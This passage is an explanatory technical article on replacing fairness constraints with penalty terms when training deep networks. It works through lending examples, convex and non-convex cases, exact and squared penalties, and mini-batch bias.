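# Fairness constraints as penalty terms in the training of deep networks

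## What does it mean to train a model under a fairness constraint, and what does a penalty put in its place?

Fairness constraints in machine learning are conditions that limit how differently a model may treat groups of people. A common one caps the difference between two groups' loan approval rates. Engineers can pursue such a condition by altering the data before training, adjusting the model's decisions afterwards, or building the condition into training. To build it into training, they either look for the best model among those that meet the condition, or replace the condition with a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups and is added to the quantity that training minimises. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units called neurons, are often trained with the penalty. The two methods give the same result for some simple models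 but can produce different deep networks.

### Training as minimisation

Suppose a lender wants to predict from an application whether the applicant will repay. A network turns the application into a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. The score depends on the network's weights θ, which may number in the millions. Training means choosing the weights so that the scores fit past outcomes.

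Practitioners minimise a smooth loss instead of the share of wrong decisions, which is the obvious measure of fit. Each decision is a yes or a no, so the share of errors moves in jumps as the weights change, and Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) explain in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* that this makes it impractical to minimise directly at scale. The usual smooth loss, the log loss, is close to zero when the model gives a high score to somebody who repaid, and it grows as the score moves away from the outcome. The training loss f(θ) is the average log loss over all past applicants.

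The gradient of f is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Computing it over the whole dataset at every step would be too slow, so stochastic gradient descent draws a random mini-batch of B examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, takes a small step against it and repeats with a fresh batch. The mini-batch gradient is noisy but equals the full gradient on average.

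The quality of the final weights depends on the shape of f. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. A convex function has no valleys other than the lowest one, so descent cannot get stuck in a worse one. Logistic regression, which converts one weighted sum of the inputs to a probability, has a convex loss.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, as a network of two neurons can show. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of x, and it computes the same function if the weights are swapped. Averaging the two sets of weights makes both weights 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x. If the absolute value was the right answer, the two original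 networks have zero loss and their midpoint has a positive loss, which is impossible for a convex loss. The same happens in full-size networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes how the straight line between two reordered copies of a trained network tends to cross a region of high loss. Finding the lowest point of such a loss is intractable. Usually the most that can be proved is that gradient training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the model there may not be a good one.

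### Four ways to measure a group gap

Suppose the lender's records cover 100 past applicants from group 1, of whom 60 repaid, and 100 from group 2, of whom 40 repaid. The model approves 54 of the repayers and 8 of the defaulters in group 1, and 30 of the repayers and 6 of the defaulters in group 2. Y = 1 means that an applicant repays, Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, and the vertical bar means "among". The group gap g is the value of some chosen quantity for group 1 minus its value for group 2.

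Demographic parity compares approval rates:

g = P(Ŷ = 1 | group 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group 2)

Here g = 0.62 − 0.36 = 0.26, and exact parity would mean g = 0. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this measure for two reasons. A lender can achieve parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. A model that predicted every outcome in the example correctly would still violate parity, because it would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other, a gap of 0.20.

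Their weaker alternative, equal opportunity, compares true positive rates, meaning approval rates among the people who repay:

g = P(Ŷ = 1 | group 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group 2, Y = 1)

The model approves 54 of 60 repayers in group 1 and 30 of 40 in group 2, so g = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Equalised odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, which are the approval rates among people who default:

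g = P(Ŷ = 1 | group 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group 2, Y = 0)

That gap is 8/40 − 6/60 = 0.10. To satisfy equalised odds, a model has to close both gaps, 0.15 and 0.10. A perfect predictor has neither gap.

The gap in average loss skips decisions and compares how well the model fits each group:

g = (average loss in group 1) − (average loss in group 2)

If the averages are 0.33 and 0.40, then g = −0.07, and the model fits group 2 worse. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compare each group with the mean over all groups instead, which keeps the number of constraints down when there are many groups. This changes what a given limit allows. Each group in the example is 0.035 from the mean, so a limit of 0.05 in their form admits a model that a limit of 0.05 on g would exclude. The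 measures also overlap. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, pointed out that if the loss is averaged over repayers only and each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, a zero gap in average loss is exactly equal opportunity.

### The constrained problem and the penalised problem

With a gap chosen, the constrained problem is

minimise f(θ) subject to |g(θ)| ≤ δ

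where the tolerance δ is the largest gap the requirement allows. Since g can have either sign, this amounts to two conditions, g ≤ δ and g ≥ −δ, and *FairGrad* (2022), which presents a method that reweights groups during training, spells them out in that way. Users can choose δ, or the law can set it. The best-known legal benchmark in the United States, the 80% rule, uses a ratio: one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The example model, at 36/62 or about 58%, fails. Ratios and differences can disagree, since approval rates of 4% and 2% differ by only two points while one is half the other.

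A model is feasible if it meets every constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position* that an infeasible model is inadmissible however low its loss. Feasibility alone is easy to achieve. For example, a model that gives every applicant the score 0.5 has equal approval rates, equal error rates and the same log loss for everyone. Finding the feasible model with the lowest loss is harder.

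The penalised problem excludes no model. It adds to the loss a term that depends on the gap, multiplied by a penalty weight λ that sets how much a gap costs relative to the loss. The three basic forms are

linear: f(θ) + λ g(θ)

absolute-value: f(θ) + λ |g(θ)|

squared: f(θ) + (λ/2) g(θ)²

The linear form goes on lowering the total as g turns negative, so it rewards a gap in the opposite direction. The absolute value treats both directions alike but has a kink at g = 0, where it has no gradient. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, proposed both the absolute-value and the squared form, and gave the missing gradient as their reason for squaring. Squaring also changes how hard the penalty pushes. Its gradient is λ g ∇g, where ∇g is the gradient of the gap, so the push weakens as the gap closes. The absolute-value penalty pushes with strength λ until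 the gap is gone. (The ½ is there only to cancel the 2 that differentiation produces.)

The tolerance has vanished from all three. A penalty can restore it by counting only the part of the gap beyond δ, as λ max(0, |g| − δ) or as (λ/2) max(0, |g| − δ)². Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, build their method on the unsquared version, partly because a constant weight suffices for it where the squared version needs a large one. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the forms add these amounts to the loss:

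| Penalty | g = 0.26 | g = 0.04 | g = −0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.260 | 0.040 | −0.260 |
| Absolute-value | 0.260 | 0.040 | 0.260 |
| Squared | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Absolute-value, beyond tolerance | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Squared, beyond tolerance | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |

At g = 0.04 the model already meets the requirement. The plain absolute-value and squared penalties still add to the loss there, so training keeps giving up some accuracy to narrow a gap that is allowed.

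The constrained problem also has a rate of exchange between loss and the fairness gap, called the Lagrange multiplier μ. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.400 with a tolerance of 0.05 and 0.397 with a tolerance of 0.06. Loosening the constraint by 0.01 lowers the best loss by 0.003, a rate of 0.3, and μ is this rate for very small changes. It is zero when the best unconstrained model already satisfies the constraint. The multiplier has the same unit as the weight λ in a linear or absolute-value penalty, loss per unit of gap, which suggests setting λ equal to μ and replacing the constraint with the penalty. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives this some support by restating a 2018 lemma by Menon and Williamson, under which a suitable weight makes the constrained and penalised problems equivalent for demographic parity and for equal opportunity. But μ depends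 on the tolerance and the data, and its value is unknown until the problem is solved. Primal-dual methods estimate it during training, raising the multiplier while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when the gap is below the tolerance.

### Why training uses scores in place of decisions

Gradient descent can shrink a gap in approval rates only if small changes in the weights change the gap, and they usually don't. Suppose a training step moves one applicant in group 2 from a score of 0.40 to 0.41. The lender still refuses the loan, so the group's approval rate stays at 0.36. The rate changes only when an applicant crosses 0.5, and then it jumps by 0.01. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) identifies the same problem in the 80% rule, whose ratio does not change when the decision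 boundary shifts but everyone stays on the same side. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to Lagrange multipliers and concludes that constraints on approval rates give gradient-based methods no useful gradient.

The standard remedy is to replace the yes/no quantity with a smooth surrogate, just as the log loss replaces the error rate. The surrogate for a group's approval rate is its average score. When one applicant in a hundred goes from 0.40 to 0.41, the average rises by 0.0001, so the gradient is nonzero. The demographic parity gap becomes the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 2. For equal opportunity, the averages include only repayers.

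Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, treat the score as a probability of approval and draw the decision at random, so the average score is exactly the expected approval rate. Real lenders apply a threshold, which makes this surrogate an approximation, and groups with equal average scores can have unequal approval rates. Where the score is itself the product, as in credit scoring, there may be nothing to approximate, because the requirement is often a bound on average outputs, as Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) observe in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*. The gap in average loss needs no surrogate either, which is why Kliachkin and colleagues chose it.

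### From convex models to networks

Early work on fair classifiers dealt mostly with convex models and used both penalties and constraints. Kamishima and colleagues added a fairness penalty to logistic regression in 2011. Zafar and colleagues instead constrained the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary to lie between −c and c, for a chosen threshold c. The problem stays convex, so a standard solver finds the best model for each threshold.

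Bechavod and Ligett returned to penalties, testing them on artificial data for 5,000 people with two yes/no features. One feature was group membership, which matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the other matched it 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the trained classifier in effect predicted the label from group membership alone, which gave a 10% error rate and the largest possible gaps in error rates between groups. As the weight on squared penalties rose from 0 to 600, the classifier came to rely entirely on the other feature, with a 20% error rate overall and equal error rates for both groups. In 2018 Donini and colleagues returned to constraints, this time for kernel methods, a family of non-linear but still convex models. Their exact problem was neither convex nor smooth, so they solved a convex version based on average scores.

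Fairness constraints had been manageable because the training problem was convex, and with deep networks it no longer was. Cotter and colleagues developed new algorithms that kept the constraint, but many engineers wanted something simpler. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that flagged items for breaking a product policy. It wrongly flagged items from one group of users 5.3 times as often as items from everyone else, and items from a second group 2.18 times as often. The team first tried adversarial training and found it sometimes unstable. They then added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the absolute correlation between the prediction and group membership, computed on items that followed the policy. They had no proof that this was optimal, but it was lightweight and stable, and it narrowed the gap significantly.

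In *FNNC* (2020), Padala and Gujar trained small networks on a loss plus λ times the amount by which the gap exceeded a tolerance, adjusting λ during training. They computed the gap from output probabilities on mini-batches of 500 or 1,000, since a gap has no meaning for a single person. Their published formula for the false positive gap divides by the size of the whole group, whereas the definition divides by the number of defaulters in it. For the lender's decisions, the formula would give 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 instead of 0.10, so the same tolerance sets a quite different limit. Buyl and colleagues later packaged penalties of this kind for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. A user can add one inside an ordinary training step, whereas the popular fairness toolkits needed to be able to retrain the whole model at will.

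Penalties have been used largely because they are convenient. A penalty leaves a single objective, which existing training code can minimise with no extra variables and, as Ramirez and colleagues note, with close to the usual computation per step. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms for constrained training and found none with convergence guarantees for the general case, in which the loss and the constraints both depend on a network and can be estimated only from samples.

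### A limit or a preference

Suppose training can reach just two models. Model P has a loss of 0.38 and a group gap of 0.08. Model Q has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.04. Under a constraint with δ = 0.05, only Q is feasible, so it is selected despite its higher loss. Under an absolute-value penalty, the choice depends on λ. At λ = 0.3 the totals are 0.404 for P and 0.412 for Q, so P is selected. At λ = 1 they are 0.46 and 0.44, so Q is selected. The choice switches at λ = 0.5, a value the fairness requirement does not specify.

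What the lender wants determines whether that dependence is a defect. If a regulator has ruled that the gap may not exceed 0.05, model P is unlawful and its lower loss is irrelevant. If the lender would merely like a smaller gap and will give up some accuracy for it, λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a given reduction in the gap, and P may be the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences like this but object to them for non-negotiable requirements. Cotter and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, add that a constraint means the same thing when others are added, while several penalty weights can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

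Raising the constraint's limit δ from 0.05 to 0.08 openly relaxes the fairness rule. Lowering the penalty's weight λ from 1 to 0.3 has the same effect in the example, since it swaps Q for P, but in a training log it looks like routine tuning.

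## Does the penalised problem have the same solution as the constrained one?

The two problems can have the same solution if the constrained problem is convex and the penalty has a suitable form and weight. A linear penalty gives the constrained solution at one particular weight, and an absolute-value penalty gives it at any large enough weight. A squared penalty gets closer to it as the weight grows, without reaching it. If the problem is not convex, a linear penalty may not give the constrained solution at any weight. With a heavily weighted squared penalty, the minimum of the penalised loss can still be near that solution, but gradient descent may end somewhere else, depending on where it starts.

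### A convex example

Suppose a lender trains a model on its loss alone, and the model ends up with a group gap g of 0.20. Narrowing the gap raises the loss, and the lowest loss available at each gap is

f(g) = ½ (g − 0.20)²

The formula leaves out the loss the model has without the constraint, because only the rise in the loss matters here. Meeting the requirement g = 0 raises the loss by 0.02. The Lagrange multiplier μ is 0.20, because the slope of f at g = 0 is −0.20.

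With a squared penalty, the total is ½ (g − 0.20)² + (λ/2) g². Its slope is (g − 0.20) + λg, which is zero when

g = 0.20 / (1 + λ)

The remaining gap is 0.10 at λ = 1, 0.02 at λ = 9 and 0.002 at λ = 99. No finite λ brings it to zero.

With a linear penalty, the slope of the penalised loss is (g − 0.20) + λ, so its minimum is at g = 0.20 − λ. The gap is therefore zero only at λ = 0.20, the value of the multiplier. At λ = 0.30 the gap is −0.10, and group 2 has the higher approval rate. An absolute-value penalty has the same effect until the gap closes. A negative gap would then raise both the loss and the penalty, so the gap stays at zero for every weight of 0.20 or more.

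| Weight λ | Gap with linear penalty | Gap with absolute-value penalty | Gap with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.182 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 9 | −1 (the lowest possible) | 0 | 0.020 |
| 99 | −1 (the lowest possible) | 0 | 0.002 |

### How large a gap the squared penalty leaves

The calculation for the squared penalty works for any smooth loss. At the lowest point of the total, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel:

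−f′(g) = λg

The left side is the rate at which the loss would fall if the gap widened a little, which is the multiplier for a constraint set at g. When the remaining gap is small, that rate is close to μ, and so

leftover gap ≈ μ/λ

In the example, the rule gives 0.022 at λ = 9 and 0.00202 at λ = 99, close to the exact values of 0.02 and 0.002. At λ = 1 it gives 0.20, twice the exact value, because the gap is large and the slope changes across it.

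A gap remains because the squared penalty has zero slope at g = 0, while the loss still falls at rate μ as the gap widens. The total therefore keeps falling until the penalty rises as fast as the loss falls.

If the penalty counts only the part of the gap beyond a tolerance δ, that excess is about μ/λ. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.3 would end at a gap of about 0.08 with λ = 10 and about 0.053 with λ = 100. Whenever meeting the constraint raises the training loss, so that μ is above zero, the trained model breaks the requirement by a small amount. With several constraints, each has its own excess. Under equalised odds, if the multipliers for the two gaps are 0.3 and 0.03, a shared weight of 10 leaves excesses of about 0.03 and 0.003.

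The lender can compensate by aiming for a smaller gap than the tolerance allows. In the convex example with a tolerance of 0.05 and λ = 9, the penalty on the excess leaves a gap of 0.065, but entering 0.033 as the tolerance reduces the gap to 0.05. A plain squared penalty with λ = 3 also gives a gap of exactly 0.05. Both corrections depend on the multiplier, which the lender does not know before solving the problem.

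Yang and colleagues derive the same reciprocal relation for non-convex models. Where training has nearly stopped, the gradient of the total objective is at most a small number ε, so the weighted penalty's gradient can exceed the loss's gradient in size by at most ε. The loss's gradient has a fixed upper bound, while the weighted penalty's gradient grows with the weight λ times the violation. The violation therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ, and reducing it to about ε takes a weight of order 1/ε. The proof assumes that at every infeasible point the penalty's gradient, before weighting, is at least a fixed multiple of the violation. This assumption is restrictive, and it fails in a simple example given later.

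### Why a heavy weight slows training

A weight of 99 shrinks the gap to 0.002, but it also greatly increases the curvature of the total. In the example, the second derivative of the loss is 1 and the second derivative of the penalty is λ, so the total has curvature 1 + λ. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η(1 + λ), so descent diverges if η exceeds 2/(1 + λ). This limit is 1 at λ = 1 but only 0.02 at λ = 99.

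With a single variable, the smaller steps don't slow training, because the slopes are steeper in the same proportion and one step of size 1/(1 + λ) reaches the lowest point. But a model has many other weights, and most of them affect accuracy more than they affect the gap. If the example also has a variable b that contributes ½ (b − 1)² to the loss and has no influence on g, the curvature in b stays at 1, while the steep direction still limits the step to about 1/(1 + λ). Each step then removes only that fraction of the remaining error in b. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 7 steps at λ = 1, 44 at λ = 9 and 459 at λ = 99.

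Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned. In a network, the penalty adds a curvature of about λ‖∇g‖² in the direction in weight space that changes the gap fastest, and little in the directions that leave the gap alone. (A further term, λg times the curvature of g itself, stays moderate, because λg settles near μ.)

*Attainability and Optimality* (2022), a study of equalised odds, reports that smaller step sizes worked better in regression experiments with penalty weights from ¼ to 16,384, especially at the larger penalty weights. Its penalty measured statistical dependence, not a squared gap, so the match with the example is loose. Smaller steps still helped even though the networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each network weight. That is unsurprising if the steep direction is a mixture of many network weights, since rescaling them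 one at a time does not isolate it.

### Exact penalties

An absolute-value penalty avoids the need for a large weight. Its push does not fade as g approaches 0, so once λ exceeds μ it can balance the loss's push at g = 0 itself. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one at a finite weight. *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (2026) states the rule for several constraints sharing one weight. If the loss and all the constraint functions are convex, the multipliers exist, and strong duality holds (the best value is the same whether one solves for the model or for the multipliers first), then any weight above the largest multiplier makes the penalty exact.

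The penalty makes the objective non-smooth where the gap is zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping over the solution. In the convex example with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the penalised objective has a slope of 0.80 just above zero, and one step moves the gap to about −0.08. Just below zero the slope is −1.20, and one step moves the gap to about +0.12. The jumps are roughly as long as the step size times λ, so a larger λ than necessary makes them longer.

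Troxell and colleagues included such a weight among the baselines in their synthetic experiments. One baseline was an absolute-value penalty whose weight they chose by trying candidates on held-out data. Another, labelled strict, used a weight of 5000 on every dataset, which was far more than the penalty needed to be exact unless the multipliers were in the thousands. In the example above, keeping the jumps under 0.01 at that weight would take steps of about 0.000002.

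### What the convex proof needs

Ramirez and colleagues give the convex case for a linear penalty in a short proof. At the constrained solution, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the constraint, multiplied by μ, cancel each other:

∇f + μ∇g = 0

This is also the condition for a stationary point of f + μg, the penalised objective with λ = μ. If f and g are convex and μ is not negative, f + μg is also convex, so its stationary points are global minima. The constrained solution therefore also solves the penalised problem.

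The constrained solution may not be the only solution to the penalised problem. If the lowest achievable loss fell in a straight line by 0.3 per unit of fairness gap, a penalty weight of 0.3 would make every point on the line equally good, and training could end at any of them. A strictly convex loss, which has no straight stretches, rules this out.

The requirement that g be convex is hard to meet for fairness constraints. A cap on the size of the gap limits both g and −g, and both are convex only if g is linear in the model's weights. The covariance that Zafar and colleagues constrained is linear for a linear classifier. The gap in average loss is the difference of two convex functions, which in general is not convex. So even logistic regression, whose training loss is convex, can lose the guarantee when the lender adds a fairness constraint.

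The first half of the proof still holds without convexity, so the constrained solution is a stationary point of f + μg. However, it is no longer guaranteed to be the lowest stationary point, or even a low one.

### An example that no linear weight can solve

In the October 2026 revision of their position paper, Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable problem to show how badly replacing a constraint with a penalty can go. The problem is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ δ, for x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.571). The cosine stands for the loss and the sine for the group gap. As x grows, the loss falls and the gap widens, so the solution is the largest x that the constraint permits. With δ = 0.5, that is x = π/6 (about 0.524), where the loss is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

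With a linear penalty, the penalised problem is to minimise cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the function is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. For any λ below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where the gap is 1, twice the tolerance. For any λ above 1, the solution is x = 0, where there is no gap but the loss is 1, which is higher than the constraint requires. At λ = 1, both endpoints are solutions.

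Minimising the total does not give the constrained solution, even when λ equals the multiplier, 0.577. The total is then 1 at one end of the interval, 0.577 at the other and 1.155 at π/6. The constrained solution, at π/6, is a stationary point, as the proof shows, but it is the maximum on the interval.

A plot of the loss against the gap shows why the penalty fails. As x moves from 0 to π/2, the point with gap sin x and loss cos x traces a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Models with the same value of loss + λ × gap lie on a straight line with slope −λ, and solving the penalised problem means sliding that line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve. The last point it touches on the quarter circle is always an endpoint. In the earlier convex example, the curve bulges towards the origin, so changing λ tilts the line and moves the point of contact smoothly along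 the curve. Each weight between 0 and 0.20 therefore gives a different gap.

For a general curve, a linear penalty can reach only the points that a string pulled tight along the curve's underside would touch. If the tolerance falls in a dent that the string bridges, no penalty weight gives the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues take this result from the older literature on problems with several objectives, and add that checking for a dent at the tolerance in effect requires solving the constrained problem there.

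The example is adapted from a blog post by two DeepMind researchers, Degrave and Korshunova. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021) examines the path of descent as well as the lowest point. On a bulging trade-off curve, changing the penalty weight λ only changes which starting points lead to which end. For instance, cos x + λ sin x peaks where tan x = λ. At λ = 0.577, descent from any x above 0.524 runs to π/2, while at λ = 2 only a start above 1.107 does. Degrave and Korshunova expect real trade-off curves to have both bulging and sagging stretches. A slight change in λ can then make the result jump from one sagging stretch to another, even when training starts from the same network weights. In a follow-up post, *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021), they compute the right multiplier in advance and keep it fixed during descent. On the bulging curve,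 some runs still end up violating the constraint.

### The squared penalty on the same example

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their critique, meaning methods that penalise the violation of a constraint rather than the constraint function itself. This exemption does not cover one common form of squared penalty. If the lender adds (λ/2) sin² x to the loss, with no allowance for the tolerance, the slope of the total is sin x (λ cos x − 1). For λ above 1, the slope is positive for small x and negative near π/2, so the low points are again the two ends. The solution is π/2 for λ below 2 and 0 for λ above 2, so this penalty fails in the same way as the linear one.

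A squared penalty on the excess, (λ/2) max(0, sin x − 0.5)², does better if λ is large enough. At λ = 4 the total falls from x = 0 to π/2, so descent ends at the infeasible end wherever it starts. A local minimum near the constrained solution first appears at λ ≈ 4.44, and it is lower than the infeasible end only when λ is above about 6.7. At λ = 20 the lowest point is at x = 0.560, where sin x is 0.531. The excess of 0.031 is close to the predicted value, μ/λ ≈ 0.029.

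| Penalty | Weight λ | x at the lowest total | sin x there | Starts that lead to π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.577 | 1.571 | 1 | above 0.524 |
| Linear | 2 | 0 | 0 | above 1.107 |
| Squared, whole gap | 4 | 0 | 0 | above 1.318 |
| Squared, beyond tolerance | 4 | 1.571 | 1 | any above 0 |
| Squared, beyond tolerance | 20 | 0.560 | 0.531 | above 1.470 |
| Squared, beyond tolerance | 200 | 0.527 | 0.503 | above 1.561 |
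| Absolute-value, beyond tolerance | 2 | 0.524 | 0.500 | above 1.107 |

The last column shows the remaining weakness. At λ = 20, descent from any x above 1.470 goes to the infeasible end, where the total is 2.5, compared with 0.857 at the lowest point. This happens because sin x is flat at π/2. Near that end, moving x hardly changes the gap, so the penalty has almost no gradient, whatever its weight, while the cosine still falls at a rate close to 1. Raising λ narrows the range of bad starting points, whose width is about 2/λ, but never removes it. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, since at π/2 the violation is 0.5 and the penalty's gradient is zero.

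With an absolute-value penalty on the excess, the penalised problem has exactly the same solution as the constrained one at λ = 2. In a convex problem, any λ above the multiplier would be enough, but here it is not. For λ between 0.577 and 1.73, the constrained solution is only a local minimum, and the penalised loss is lower at the infeasible end.

Combining a linear and a squared penalty removes the remaining constraint violation without a huge weight. The augmented Lagrangian does this by adding both μ (sin x − 0.5) and a squared penalty to the loss. The linear term pushes against the loss even when the gap is exactly at its limit, whereas a squared penalty alone pushes only once the gap exceeds it. The squared term makes the total curve upwards around the solution. In the example, any squared-penalty weight λ above 1.54 turns the constrained solution from a local maximum into a local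 minimum, with a gap of exactly 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues cite the general theorem that, under standard regularity conditions, a large enough squared term makes the constrained solution a strict local minimum, provided that the multiplier μ is right. The correct multiplier still has to be found.

### How common are dents in real trade-off curves?

The quarter-circle example shows that a linear penalty can fail, but not that it usually does. Dents in the trade-off curve may be mild in large models. The log loss is convex in the scores, and a gap in average scores is linear in them, so if a model could give every applicant any score, the problem would be convex in the scores and the curve would have no dents.

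*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* describes a similar case for yes/no decisions and gives the best classifier at each weight of a linear penalty when every classifier is available. For demographic parity with known group membership, the penalty moves the groups' approval thresholds apart. If the two groups are the same size and the threshold is 0.5 without a penalty, a weight of 0.2 raises the favoured group's threshold to 0.6 and lowers the other's to 0.4. If the applicants' chances of repaying are spread smoothly, the gap in approval rates narrows smoothly as the weight rises, and the lender can get any gap it wants by choosing the weight.

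Degrave and Korshunova warn against relying on this kind of argument. A loss that is convex in the outputs is not enough, because the shape of the curve also depends on which outputs the model's weights can produce. A small network cannot produce them all. Even if a very large one perhaps can on its training data, the curve then describes only the best networks at each gap, which gradient descent may not find.

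The experiments in the position paper do not settle the question either. In one, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and required that at most half of its weights be active. This constrained size rather than fairness, but the penalty was linear and the model was a network. As they raised the penalty weight from 0.001 to 1 over seven runs, the share of active weights fell steadily, from 84.5% to 68.1%, 54.2%, 50.5%, 46.9%, 39.0% and 25.3%, with no sign of a jump from one extreme to the other.

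Their other experiment used a linear classifier on 400 points and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. A penalty weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight they tried, 2.15, gave 75%. The constrained method met the target with a final multiplier of 1.83, between those two weights, and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that works. Both experiments therefore show that a suitable weight can be hard to find. The evidence that sometimes no weight works comes from the one-variable example and the general theory, and how often this happens with fairness constraints on deep networks is an open question.

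### When a changing multiplier has nowhere to settle

One remedy when a fixed linear weight fails is to change the weight during training, as primal-dual methods do. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, describe this as a game. One player chooses the model to minimise the Lagrangian, which is the loss plus the weighted constraint violations, and the other chooses the weights, called multipliers, to maximise it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium with a single model and a single set of multipliers exists in a convex problem with suitable limits on the choices, but may not exist in a non-convex one.

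Their counterexample has a rectangle of possible models, a strictly concave loss, and three linear constraints that leave a triangle of feasible models inside the rectangle. For any multipliers, the model player's best choice is a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners are infeasible. The multiplier player then raises the weights on the violated constraints, the model player moves to another corner, and the process never settles.

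An equilibrium does exist if the players may randomise. The model player then draws one of several models at random for each decision. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan proved that m + 1 models are always enough, where m is the number of constraints. The cosine example has one constraint, so two models suffice. With the tolerance at 0.5, they are the two ends of the interval, each with probability one half, and the multiplier is 1. The average gap is 0.5, which meets the requirement, and the average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.866 for the best single feasible model. However, a lender using this solution would choose at random which of the two models judges each applicant, and one of them, used alone, would break the rule by a wide margin.

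Many fairness requirements are linear constraints, which engineers usually handle through the Lagrangian. In non-convex problems, the Lagrangian may have no equilibrium with a single model. For this reason, Jiang, Wu and Nachum proposed replacing the linear penalty terms with squared ones in *Stochastic Learning of Additive Second-Order Penalties with Applications to Fairness*, submitted to ICLR 2019. Training then minimises one objective with a fixed penalty weight, which avoids the instability of a two-player game. They reported that the method learned suitably fair classifiers on several standard benchmarks.

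The cosine example supports the core of the argument. With δ = 0.5, no fixed linear weight gives the constrained solution and no single model is an equilibrium, while a squared penalty on the excess, with λ fixed at 20 throughout training, comes within 0.031 of the tolerance. The drawbacks are that some excess remains and the result depends on the starting point. The weight must also be large enough, since at λ = 4 the squared penalty leads to the infeasible end.

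Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan considered penalties on violations but rejected them because finding out whether a constraint is violated, and by how much, requires evaluating it on the whole dataset, which rules out efficient stochastic training. Jiang, Wu and Nachum addressed the same difficulty with a method for computing the gradient of a squared penalty from mini-batches.

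## Why do mini-batches distort a squared penalty, and how is that corrected?

A squared penalty depends on the group gap over the whole training set, but each training step uses only a mini-batch, whose gap differs from the true one by chance. These positive and negative errors cancel over many batches, but their squares are never negative, so the batch penalty is on average larger than the true one. Training also reduces this excess, mostly by giving people in the same group more similar scores, which makes the model less accurate. Larger batches shrink the distortion, and a few methods remove it.

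### How noise inflates the squared gap

Let ĝ be the gap in one batch. It varies around the true gap g, and its variance Var(ĝ) is its average squared distance from g. For any random quantity, the average of the square is the square of the average plus the variance:

E[ĝ²] = g² + Var(ĝ)

where E means the average over all possible batches. If the batch contains n₁ people from group 1 and n₂ from group 2, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances within the groups, then

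Var(ĝ) = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

Suppose a model approves exactly 50% of each group, and every batch contains 16 people from each. A yes/no decision with a 50% rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the gap measured in a batch has variance Var(ĝ) = 0.25/16 + 0.25/16 = 0.031. The true gap is zero, but the squared batch gap averages 0.031, which is what an exactly measured gap of about 18 percentage points would give. Even an ordinary batch, with nine approvals in one group and seven in the other, has a gap of 0.125.

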